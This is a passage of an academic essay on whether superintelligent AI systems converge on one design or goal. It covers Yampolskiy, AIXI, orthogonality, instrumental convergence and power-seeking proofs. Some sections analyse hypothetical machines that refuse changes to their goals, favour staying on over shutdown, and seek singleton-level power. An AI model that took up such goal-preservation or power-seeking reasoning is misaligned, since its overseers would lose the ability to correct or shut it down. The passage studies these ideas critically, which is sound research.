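Yampolskiy illustrates the approach to a limit with a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Some compilers also make the translated program run faster, and such a compiler can be run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second another 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The total gain is less than 24 per cent. The gains run out because a faster compiler applies the same optimizations in less time but has no new ones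 to apply.

The compiler example shows a process that stops, but compilers written by different teams would stop at different designs. The example also comes from Yampolskiy's discussion of ordinary self-improvement. He describes recursive self-improvement as free of diminishing returns, and systems that never ran out of gains would never settle on a final design. To get convergence, he has to assume that the gains stay large for a long time and then run out near some ultimate limit.

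He credits the compiler example to the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who doubted that an isolated machine could make itself superintelligent. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world, and that superhuman intelligence can emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies. If he is right, the world in which a system develops will partly determine what it becomes.

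Yampolskiy reports a result from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that raises a related problem. A program that rewrites itself without outside input gains hardly any information, because its millionth version can be specified by the first version and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. Two such programs could still become alike by shedding whatever made them different, so the argument depends heavily on its third step, in which they shorten their code.

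### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. The first million digits of pi look random but also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would make a much shorter program possible.

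No program can calculate this quantity for every string. Suppose a program of a few thousand bits could. With a few more instructions, it could search for a string whose complexity exceeds a million bits and print the first one it found. But by definition, no program that short can print such a string. A self-improving system therefore has no general way to confirm that it has reached the shortest version of itself. Yampolskiy lists a similar obstacle, Rice's theorem, which implies that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program has a property such as high intelligence. He notes that a program designed for a particular purpose may escape the theorem, since its designer knows more about it than about a program picked at random.

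A more basic difficulty is that shortening a program does not generally make it faster. A short chess program can find the best move in an endgame by trying every continuation, but a much longer program that includes an enormous table of stored answers can reply at once. A system that needed speed would often use the longer code, and different systems might make different compromises between length, speed and memory.

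### AIXI, an ideal agent

Yampolskiy expects the systems to converge on a practical relative of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pictures an agent that deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime without knowing in advance how its environment works. Apart from some notation for past events, the rule for its next action *y* is:

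choose the *y* with the highest value of: max over *p* of Σ over *q* of 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) × *V*(*p*, *q*)

In words, AIXI considers every plan *p* for what to do now and how to respond to whatever might happen later. It tests each plan against every program *q* that could be running the world and is consistent with what AIXI has already seen. For each pair, it calculates the total reward *V* that the plan would earn in that world up to some final cycle, then multiplies the reward by a weight that halves with every extra bit in the program's length *ℓ*. It adds up these weighted rewards for each plan and takes the first action of the plan with the highest total.

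Suppose that only two programs fit what AIXI has seen so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shorter one gets eight times the weight of the longer. Pressing a red button earns 1 point if the shorter program is correct and nothing otherwise, while pressing a blue button earns 6 points if the longer one is correct and nothing otherwise. Multiplying points by relative weights gives red 8 and blue 6, so AIXI presses red. If blue earned 10 points, AIXI would press blue. The weights are a precise form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, but a large enough reward can still justify acting on a complicated one.

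Hutter gives what he calls strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He ranks agents by the reward they can expect in every situation, using the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions, so AIXI ranks first by definition. He believed that the ranking reliably measured intelligence but had not proved it. The weights also depend somewhat on which reference machine runs the programs.

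Nobody can build AIXI, because its calculation covers infinitely many programs and no computer could finish it. Hutter constructed a limited version that considers only programs up to length *l* and limits each to time *t*. It outperforms any other agent within the same limits, but its computing time per cycle is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*, and for programs of just 100 bits 2^*l* is about 10^30. AIXI also shows that a brief definition doesn't make a design fast, since its own fits on one line but would take forever to run. Yampolskiy doesn't explain how a system would get from that definition to something fast enough to use.

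### When convergence fails

Yampolskiy's argument is labeled a theorem in its heading, but he offers only a thought experiment, which he describes as an intuition, and no proof. He also names conditions under which the systems would not converge.

Intelligent systems may not converge on one optimal design if intelligence has no upper limit. Yampolskiy mentions one reason to think it has none: if intelligence is the ability to find patterns in data, a pattern can always involve one more variable, so there is always a harder problem to solve.

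Convergence also fails if many programs have the maximum ability and the same Kolmogorov complexity. Such ties are easy to produce by swapping two instructions whose order doesn't matter, and it makes no difference which of those programs a machine runs. But equally short and equally able programs might also have different goals, and then the choice between them would matter a great deal.

The remaining exception is systems that are not generally intelligent and have each adapted to a different environment. Even the designs of general systems might depend somewhat on their environment. Light takes more than a quarter of an hour to cross the Earth's orbit, so a machine spread around a star could hardly use the same design as one that fits in a room.

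Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy discusses problems that bear on convergence, though he doesn't apply them to it. Some possible designs may be local maxima, which every small change makes worse. Systems that improve in small steps from different starting points could get stuck on different ones. He also worries that bugs too mild to affect performance may accumulate from one generation to the next, as mutations do in living things. This would tend to keep separate lines of machines distinct.

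A weaker form of the claim is much easier to believe. Systems that face the same physics and mathematics would probably discover many of the same methods, as engineers in different countries build similar wings. Their beliefs and methods would then converge, but their designs could still differ in many ways.

### From one design to one agent

Yampolskiy says that convergence implies a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but he doesn't spell out the steps. Bostrom's example of a singleton that forms by convergence involves shared values, which a shared design does not guarantee. Two copies of the same chess program, for example, have opposing goals when they play each other.

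AIXI has the same feature. Every copy maximises the reward that arrives through its own input. If one copy is rewarded for protecting a forest and another for cutting it down, they will work against each other even though their code is identical. Hutter expected that humans would eventually be the agent's environment and would want to use the reward to dictate what was good and what was wrong.

A designer could instead write the goal into the program. Yampolskiy leaves open whether that part of the code must stay unchanged as a system improves, and compares it to stretches of DNA that are the same across related species. If it must, systems that began with different goals will keep different code. Otherwise, a machine might discard the goal it inherited, and he thinks an AI is likely to remove constraints its programmers put in. But the machine would still need something to maximise, and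 the drive for shorter code does not determine what.

So identical programs form a single agency only if their goals refer to the same things. "Keep this machine running" refers to a different machine for each copy, while "Let there be as much knowledge as possible, wherever it is" refers to the same state of the world for all of them. Copies with the second goal could pool their resources without conflict if they also shared enough information to agree on a plan.

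Yampolskiy speculates that the converged systems could cooperate even across cosmic distances. Each would recognise the others as the same agent and could perfectly simulate what they would do. Writers on decision theory call this acausal cooperation, meaning cooperation between parties that cannot affect each other.

The usual illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two copies that receive the same information will make the same choice, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 each. A copy that understands this has a reason to cooperate. Critics reply that one copy's choice cannot change what a distant copy does, and that defecting scores more whatever the other does. Identical machines would take the same side in this dispute,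 but if they sided with the critics, both would defect.

The case is weaker for machines in different galaxies, because a common program makes two machines act alike only if they receive the same inputs, and these machines have received different ones. Perfect simulation is also hard to reconcile with the obstacles Yampolskiy himself lists. One is that a system needs all of its memory to model itself and has none left to record the result. A copy may not need to simulate its twin, since it can treat its own decision as evidence of what the twin decides. That works for general policies, such as whether to keep promises, but not for plans that depend on local facts.

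The machines must also have something to gain from a bargain. A machine whose only goal is its own reward gets nothing from a partner too distant to affect it, and one whose goal is as much knowledge as possible everywhere will produce its share without a bargain. A bargain makes sense between these extremes, for example if each machine cares mostly about its own galaxy and a little about the other's. Even then the pair would not be one singleton, since neither could stop a threat in the other's territory.

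Yampolskiy also suggests that humanity is heading for the same point more slowly. People could then learn their own purpose by studying a converged machine, along with their "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This would be true only if the machine's design fixed its final goals, a step the argument lacks.

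### The argument from moral truth

An argument from moral philosophy is meant to supply that step. Suppose that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them, as statements about prime numbers are. A superintelligence would find them because it would be extremely good at discovering truths. Suppose also that anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong is moved to avoid it. Superintelligences everywhere would then come to want what morality requires.

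If moral truths exist and superintelligences find them, their moral beliefs will converge. Their final goals will converge too only if understanding a moral truth motivates one to act on it, a view philosophers call motivational internalism. This view is open to doubt, because some people seem to know perfectly well that they are doing wrong and feel nothing. Defenders of internalism can reply that such people don't truly understand the word "wrong" and only repeat what others mean by it. But if true understanding includes being moved, a machine could predict every moral judgement a wise person would make and still lack that understanding, and there is no longer much reason to expect intelligence alone to provide it.

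The standard objection goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who observed that facts about what *is* cannot by themselves establish what *ought* to be. A plan also needs a value, and a machine could start from any value. The LessWrong post *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* concedes that this objection is strong for a machine's final goal, but argues that it is weak for the way the machine pursues that goal.

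A reader's comment on another post, *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, suggests how morality might enter by that route. If an agent's whole environment is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation could count as a moral truth and a convergent value there, because defectors lose the benefits of cooperation in later rounds. But an agent that cooperates for those benefits has adopted cooperation as a means to its other goals. Permanent defection by both sides can also be stable in the repeated game, and a superintelligence with a decisive lead may face no later rounds.

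Even if internalism is true, superintelligences need not all end up with the same goal. Morality might consist mostly of prohibitions and leave agents otherwise free to do as they like. But a single prohibition would be enough to explain the silent sky if it ruled out colonising space and every superintelligence felt bound by it.

Supporters of moral truth can point out that societies with little contact have arrived at similar rules about fairness and killing. Evolutionary debunking arguments, which Dale and Saad discuss in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, weaken this kind of evidence. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines them. If groups that played fair left more descendants, people would find fairness compelling whether or not it was truly good. Likewise, if competition pushed all machines towards one goal,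 their agreement would not be evidence that they had discovered a moral truth.

### The argument from selection

Some people expect competition to do that. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from a 2026 forum debate, defends this view but rejects the moral argument, because a machine could map human morality perfectly without adopting it. The essay argues against a strong reading of the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states as "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". It grants that such agents are possible but denies that they would be the likely winners of a long contest.

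The stock example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. It must learn enough science and strategy to beat everyone else. As its picture of physics changes, it must keep working out what still counts as a paperclip. It must go on caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that values intelligence and power for their own sake has none of these burdens. Selection should therefore favor such rivals, until the surviving agents want intelligence itself. If this is right, intelligent systems converge on the same final goals as well as the same means.

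The author offers human beings as weak evidence. Evolution gave people drives for food, status and exploration. Combined with general intelligence, those drives led people to build particle colliders and rockets, and some to ruin their lives through devotion to chess. This is decent evidence that intelligence can transform goals, but it does little to show that they converge, because humans now have a wider range of aims than their ancestors had, including the essay's other examples of monasteries, abstract mathematics and concern for animals.

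A paperclip maximiser could also escape the handicap by postponing its paperclips and, like its rival, doing science and gathering resources for as long as the contest lasted. The author replies that the motive also has to survive reflection and unforeseen changes, which may be harder for a narrow goal. That could be true, but nobody has measured how large the disadvantage is.

A small handicap might not decide the contest. Suppose two machines each start at 1,000 tonnes and grow towards the mass of all the stars in the Galaxy, about 10^41 kilograms. One doubles in every period, and the other, slowed by its goal, grows by a factor of 1.98. The first needs roughly 116 doublings, by which time it is about three times as large as the second. If the slower machine had started two periods earlier, it would be ahead. The 1 per cent handicap is invented, but growth on this scale ends before a machine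 with such a small advantage can overcome much of a head start.

It is also unclear whether selection favours intelligence. One reader of the essay objected that ants are enormously successful, and that swarms of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete very clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. But selection favours whatever persists and spreads. Another forum post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, predicts that the AI best at continuing to exist will win, because it wastes nothing on other goals, such as making paperclips. Such an AI might value intelligence only as a means of survival.

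A singleton is the hardest case for the selection argument, because a machine with a narrow goal needs to win only once and can then suppress all competitors. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest objection and answers that even a singleton must still repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it cannot fully foresee. In the same forum debate, a defender of the argument added that Rome and the British Empire each dominated a smaller world, and that when they stagnated and broke up, competition resumed among the parts. The post on natural selection similarly predicts that the winning AI will become the only one and later fragment into competitors.

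These replies show that a singleton has to remain capable, which is convergence in means, but not that it must come to value capability for its own sake. Selection works on variants that reproduce at different rates, and a singleton could decide which variants existed. Bostrom counts this as an advantage of a singleton, which could deliberately change what counts as fitness within its population. The old empires also had outside rivals and mortal rulers, and none could restore its officials from an error-corrected copy, as the institutions Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could. The argument would apply again if copies of the singleton drifted apart over interstellar distances, or if a flaw in its controls let some part of it reproduce freely. The essay's author accepts that a singleton that locked in a narrow goal before selection could act would count against the prediction.

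If selection does eventually prevail, it becomes harder to explain why we see no sign of superintelligence in the sky. Agents that want ever more intelligence have a reason to gather matter and energy, and the essay's author expects them to use the stars to gain more capacity. Yampolskiy likewise describes a self-improving system that expands at the speed of light and turns surrounding matter into computing material, though he thinks it would very likely try to pack that matter into a small, dense body to shorten its internal delays.

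## The case that intelligent systems remain different

A single design or final goal can emerge everywhere only if something eliminates the alternatives. In 1997 Bostrom considered the possibility that every superintelligence might discover the same reason not to colonise space. He later argued that intelligence by itself rules out hardly any goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same means, such as staying in existence and improving its technology. If both are correct, superintelligences with separate origins may behave alike for long periods without sharing a final goal.

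### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A navigation program finds the quickest route to whatever address someone enters, and better maps don't give it a preference among addresses. Bostrom thinks much the same is true of a superintelligence, which could devote its abilities to human welfare or to counting the grains of sand on one island.

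He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also warns that the thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, so someone who knew how to build a superintelligence might still not know how to give it the goal they wanted.

Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might still have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner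 who schedules his dental surgery for Tuesdays.

A defender of convergence can object that this definition of intelligence leaves out the disputed ability to see which ends are worth having. If wisdom includes that ability, a brilliant planner who lacks it is not superintelligent in the full sense. That may be what the word should mean, but the planner could still defeat a wiser machine in a war, and a distant astronomer would then see the results of the planner's goals.

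The more serious objection is that a possible mind may never exist, or may not last. Bostrom's claims about which minds are possible are compatible with the selection argument, which holds that competition favours agents that value intelligence itself. He does suggest how actual machines might get their goals. Competent designers could choose them, or a machine copied from a human brain could inherit human motives. Either way, a planet's machines would resemble their makers, and makers on another planet might want something else.

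### Same beliefs, opposite acts

Suppose two machines, Counter and Keeper, each run an identical planetary system with a barren planet the size of Mars. Counter's final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and Keeper's is to have as much undisturbed land as possible. They have the same evidence, draw the same conclusions from it and plan equally well.

Each machine can dismantle the planet to build computers or leave it alone. Both believe the project has a 90 per cent chance of success. Success would raise total output from 100 trillion digits to 1,000 trillion, and failure would leave it at 100 trillion. Either way, the work would ruin all 145 million square kilometres of land. The expected number of digits from dismantling is therefore 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910 trillion.

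| Act | Expected digits of pi (Counter's goal) | Undisturbed land (Keeper's goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantle the planet | 910 trillion | 0 |
| Leave it alone | 100 trillion | 145 million km² |

Counter dismantles its planet and Keeper leaves its own alone. Even if they exchanged all their data and agreed on every number in the table, neither would have a reason to change its decision. More intelligence might improve the estimate of 90 per cent, but it would not determine which column either machine uses to decide.

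The example also shows that different goals can call for the same means. If an asteroid were heading for the planet, both machines would want to deflect it, Counter to save its building material and Keeper to save the land. But if they shared one planetary system, they would be rivals because both would want control of the same planet.

The two machines might instead bargain. In a system with two such planets, they could dismantle one and preserve the other, and might even rewrite themselves to share a combined goal. Bargaining is a promising way for machines that meet to reach agreement, but it gives no reason to expect the same agreement in another galaxy, where the machines would have started with different goals.

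### Why an agent protects its goals

If goals were easy to change, argument or accident might erase these differences. Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent would resist such changes. Suppose someone offers to turn Counter into a second Keeper. Counter predicts that its altered self would leave the planet alone and calculate 100 trillion digits, whereas it expects to calculate 910 trillion if it stays as it is. It judges the offer by the goal it has now, so it refuses. Bostrom considers preserving goals in one sense more basic than self-preservation, because software can copy itself. A machine might let someone delete it if another copy with the same goal carried on.

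Agents that protect their goals in this way keep whatever differences they had when they first became able to do so. Two machines that began with slightly different goals would each protect their own, and further reflection would mostly make each machine better at pursuing the goals it already had.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is irrational in this sense if it does not take the means necessary to achieve a goal it currently has, and it no longer has a goal it has abandoned. So Counter could become Keeper without ever neglecting a goal it had at the time.

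According to a reply posted on LessWrong to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, AIs may well judge the whole future by their present values. Such an agent maximises the expected sum of V₀(s_t), where s_t is the state of the world at time *t* and V₀ is how the agent values states now. It uses V₀ to decide today whether to make a change that would alter its values next year. The reply seems right about an agent like Counter, whose goal is about how many digits there will be, no matter who calculates them. Accepting a change to its values is an act, and Counter would perform it while still wanting digits. The timing argument works better for an agent that only wants to satisfy whatever desires it has at each moment.

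Even an agent that looks ahead may sometimes change its goals, and Bostrom describes four circumstances in which it might:

- Others can inspect its goals, and it gains from having goals they trust. A machine might make keeping its promises a final goal in order to get better deals.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
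- Part of its goal takes up memory and is very unlikely ever to affect a decision, so it deletes that part.

The first two could make machines in regular contact more alike. The fourth favours simpler goals, somewhat as Yampolskiy expects machines to favour shorter code. But many goals are simple. For example, "calculate digits of pi" is about as short as "calculate digits of the square root of two".

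People also change their values more readily than this argument suggests. Bostrom mentions people who don't much like children but decide to have one, expecting to love it once it is born. He thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what their values are. A machine with similarly vague goals might stay open to persuasion for a long time, which is probably the best argument for expecting reflection to produce convergence.

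### How far means converge

The instrumental convergence thesis is itself a claim about convergence, and several researchers have tried to prove a version of it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a simplified world called a Markov decision process. The world consists of separate states. At each step the agent takes an action, moves to a state and collects that state's reward, and a discount rate γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state *s* as

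(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*) is the value of the best plan that starts from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The average covers many possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off machine stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of a single draw, 1/2. A machine that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. With a hundred states to choose from, the average is about 0.99.

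Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose a machine must end up either switched off, in a workshop or in a library, and these states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Only two of the six possible orders give the highest reward to being off, so the other four favour staying on. With a thousand possible end states besides being off, 1,000 of every 1,001 shuffles would favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result and applied one to the video game Pac-Man. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, avoiding immediate death is best under most reward functions, although most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

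The proofs cover optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, but trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues also constructed an environment in which most reward functions favour a path that leads to less power. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring that what holds for most shuffles of an agent's values also holds for most agents. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts gives a shuffle that favours crime, and adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more. But the extra shuffles do not make him more likely to become a criminal, because his values did not come from a shuffle.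 Designers and training would likewise make some machine goals far more probable than others.

His other main example is Dreamland, a vast network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If engineers replace the single "off" state with a large enough Dreamland, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Engineers could then make a dangerous machine harmless by offering it Dreamland. One could object that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this objection, but points out that accepting it means giving up the method of counting states, and with it the original conclusion about shutdown.

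Thorstad also separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about strength of desire, observing that a state can seek power without trying to obliterate all its competitors. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom also needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, an agent already almost certain of success has little to gain from more resources.

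In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis by imagining an agent with randomly selected desires. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. His results support Bostrom's claim that agents tend to protect their goals, which is the part of Bostrom's case that gives the most reason to expect agents to remain different.

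*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is the best defence of convergent power-seeking, and responds in part to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities for what happens. He proves that if one option's range includes all of another's and extends beyond it in every direction, an agent with a randomly generated goal will almost certainly take the first. Real choices usually involve trade-offs, though, and he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one such agents will prefer.

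An example based on his proof has ten possible outcomes. A machine can either rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. If it would accept any outcome but one, it should rule that one out, which guarantees success, whereas making an acceptable outcome more likely gives it only an 11 in 12 chance. If it would accept only one outcome, it should make that one more likely, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance, compared with 1 in 9 if it rules out another. So a machine that would accept many outcomes and one that would accept few will want different kinds of power.

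Tarsney finds an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want this power, unless it already expected to do very well without it or trying to get it would set back its goal too much. Means therefore converge most strongly when an agent has a real chance of becoming a singleton. This gives the singleton hypothesis some support, if such a chance arises and the agent maximises expected value as Tarsney assumes. But Counter and Keeper would still have different goals after taking that chance, and one would dismantle planets while the other protected them.

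### The shortest program depends on the language

Yampolskiy argues that machines will converge in design because they will all shorten their code to the same minimal program. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. An operation that takes one instruction in one language may take a hundred in another.

Suppose A and B are the two shortest programs with maximum intelligence. In one language, A takes 1,000 bits and B takes 1,010, while in another the lengths are reversed. Machines that use the first language will settle on A and those that use the second on B, even though all of them have followed Yampolskiy's rule perfectly.

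Defenders of the rule can appeal to the invariance theorem, a basic result about Kolmogorov complexity. A program written in one language will run in another if it comes with an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the program. If interpreters between two languages take 5,000 bits in each direction, changing the language can alter the length of the shortest code for any behaviour by at most 5,000 bits. The change can therefore reverse which of two behaviours has the shorter code only if the two lengths differ by no more than 10,000 bits.

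This is a good reply if the aim is to show that the final programs would have similar lengths. But 10,000 bits is about half a page of text, ample room to specify a different final goal. Perhaps physics supplies a natural language, since all the machines must run on matter that obeys the same laws. But nobody has yet identified it, and machines with different histories would each have to choose it independently.

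### AIXI and its reference machine

The choice of language causes more trouble for AIXI, the ideal agent that Yampolskiy expects the machines to approximate. AIXI's reference machine, in effect a programming language, affects how much weight AIXI gives to each possible world. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave very badly for as long as it runs.

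The construction starts, roughly, with a routine that earns a modest reward, say 0.5 points per cycle. It then uses a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world where any departure from the routine brings zero reward forever. AIXI might, for example, give this world a weight of 99 per cent and give the remaining 1 per cent to a world where departing earns 1 point per cycle. Departing then has an expected reward of 0.01 points per cycle, so AIXI keeps to the routine. The two worlds look identical to an agent that never departs, so AIXI never gets evidence against the zero-reward world.

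The choice of language matters much less for a program that only predicts. If two such programs use different languages but receive the same data, the data gradually outweigh the difference between them. But AIXI's own actions determine which data it receives, so two versions with different languages could behave differently forever, even with the same goal and unlimited computing power.

Leike and Hutter also greatly weakened the standard claims that AIXI is optimal. They showed that any policy a computer can carry out scores close to the maximum on the usual measure of intelligence under some choice of reference machine. Every policy is also Pareto optimal across all computable worlds, meaning that no other policy does better in one world without doing worse in another. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of reference machine, although it might still serve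 as a standard for AI.

Their reference machine is contrived, since it practically has the threat built in. A more ordinary one might lead to sensible behaviour, but it is hard to say what makes a reference machine ordinary without relying on the habits of human programmers. A designer could also make the agent experiment from time to time, so that it learned the threat was not real. But where some mistakes are fatal, the agent has to judge in advance which experiments are safe, and that judgement again depends on its initial weights.

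### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems offer a more general argument against a single best design. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known versions in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). These cover methods that search for a good solution by trying candidates one at a time, without repeats. All such methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with equal weight on each.

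For example, say each of three boxes either contains a coin or is empty, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whatever order a searcher opens the boxes in, the first coin is in the first box opened in four arrangements, in the second box in two, and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. No rule for choosing the next box can help, because the contents of one box give no information about the others. Yampolskiy himself cites the theorems as an obstacle to searching all possible mind designs without information that narrows the search.

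The argument's weakness is that its average gives every problem equal weight. Almost all of those problems have no pattern, but the real world is full of patterns. Tomorrow's temperature is usually close to today's, and the same chemistry works on different planets. If a coin is usually in the third box, a searcher who opens that box first will do better than the others. A method that exploits regularities found throughout the universe could therefore be the best everywhere, and a believer in convergence can accept the theorems without giving up anything important.

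They do show that such a design would succeed because of facts about our universe. Machines would converge on it only to the extent that they faced similar problems. A general system might handle other problems by choosing among many specialised methods. Machines in different surroundings could then share an overall plan but differ in most of their parts.

### Whether reflection brings people together

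Humans offer a test of reflection's effect on values that should favour convergence, because they share a planet, a kind of brain and much of their culture. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask whether a future society would aim at what is truly best. They think it unlikely that there would be widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people reach the correct moral view and act on it.

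One reason intelligent systems may remain different is that much of what people agree on today is useful for almost any purpose. People with very different ideals can all support better health, more wealth and greater freedom. With very advanced technology, each group could pursue its ideal much further, and the ideals might have little in common. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants beings to get whatever they prefer could support the same hospital today, yet disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy.

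The essay's conclusion does not depend on whether moral truths exist. If they don't, people who begin with different values have no obvious reason to end up with the same ones. If they do, people might discover them but not care enough to act on them, especially if the truths turned out to be strange or demanding.

However, nobody has yet reflected on their values under good conditions, because people have short lives, limited knowledge and strong personal interests. A far richer society could satisfy most selfish desires with a small part of its resources, leaving more for moral aims, and AI advisers could help people find mistakes in their reasoning. Past changes also give some support for convergence. Slavery was once legal across much of the world, and today no government openly defends it. But abolition spread partly because Britain used its navy and diplomacy against the slave trade,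 and because campaigners learned from one another across borders. Civilisations that have never met could not influence each other in these ways.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. If one group cares mainly about life on Earth and another about distant galaxies, a trade could give each nearly everything it wants without either changing its view. But they worry that groups might use threats to get their way, which could destroy much of the value that trade would create.

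The conclusions people reach through reflection may also depend on the order in which they meet the arguments. A person who first accepts that only happiness matters may dismiss later intuitions about fairness as errors, while someone who begins with fairness may reject the claim about happiness because it conflicts with those intuitions. A superintelligence could avoid part of this problem by considering the arguments in every order. If different orders led to different conclusions, it would still need a rule for choosing among them, and people also disagree about what that rule should be.

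## Whether current AI systems are becoming alike

AI systems, like people, can be used to test whether minds become more alike as they become more intelligent. Developers have built many systems with very different levels of ability, and researchers can examine their internal workings in detail. Several groups have compared how different systems represent the same pictures and sentences, which outcomes they choose when asked, and what they write. Representations are closest to beliefs and choices are closest to goals, so systems could agree in one but not the other.

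### Comparing two networks

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which researchers call its representation of the input. The list gives the input's position on a kind of map with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two networks' maps have different axes, so comparing the numbers directly would be pointless, but researchers can check whether the same inputs lie close together on both.

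*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data and training objectives. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the same world casts them for every network.

Their best-known test used 1,024 pairs of Wikipedia images and captions. For each pair, they listed the ten images closest to its image on a vision model's map and the ten captions closest to its caption on a language model's map. If three of the ten captions belong to images on the other list, the pair scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all pairs, and unrelated maps would score about 0.01.

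Huh and colleagues found that language models better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could handle more tasks had more similar representations, while the weak models' representations varied. But the alignment score between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

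"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect AI systems to converge. Fewer representations work for a large set of tasks than for a small one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. This preference for simplicity resembles the drive towards shorter code in Yampolskiy's argument, but it comes from training rather than from a machine rewriting itself.

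They also derived convergence mathematically for an idealised world. A network there learns to tell whether two observations, *a* and *b*, occurred close together in time. Up to a constant, the similarity it ends up assigning to them is

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together, and P(*a*) and P(*b*) are the probabilities of each by itself. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8. Only probabilities appear in the formula, so a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from sounds should arrive at the same similarities.

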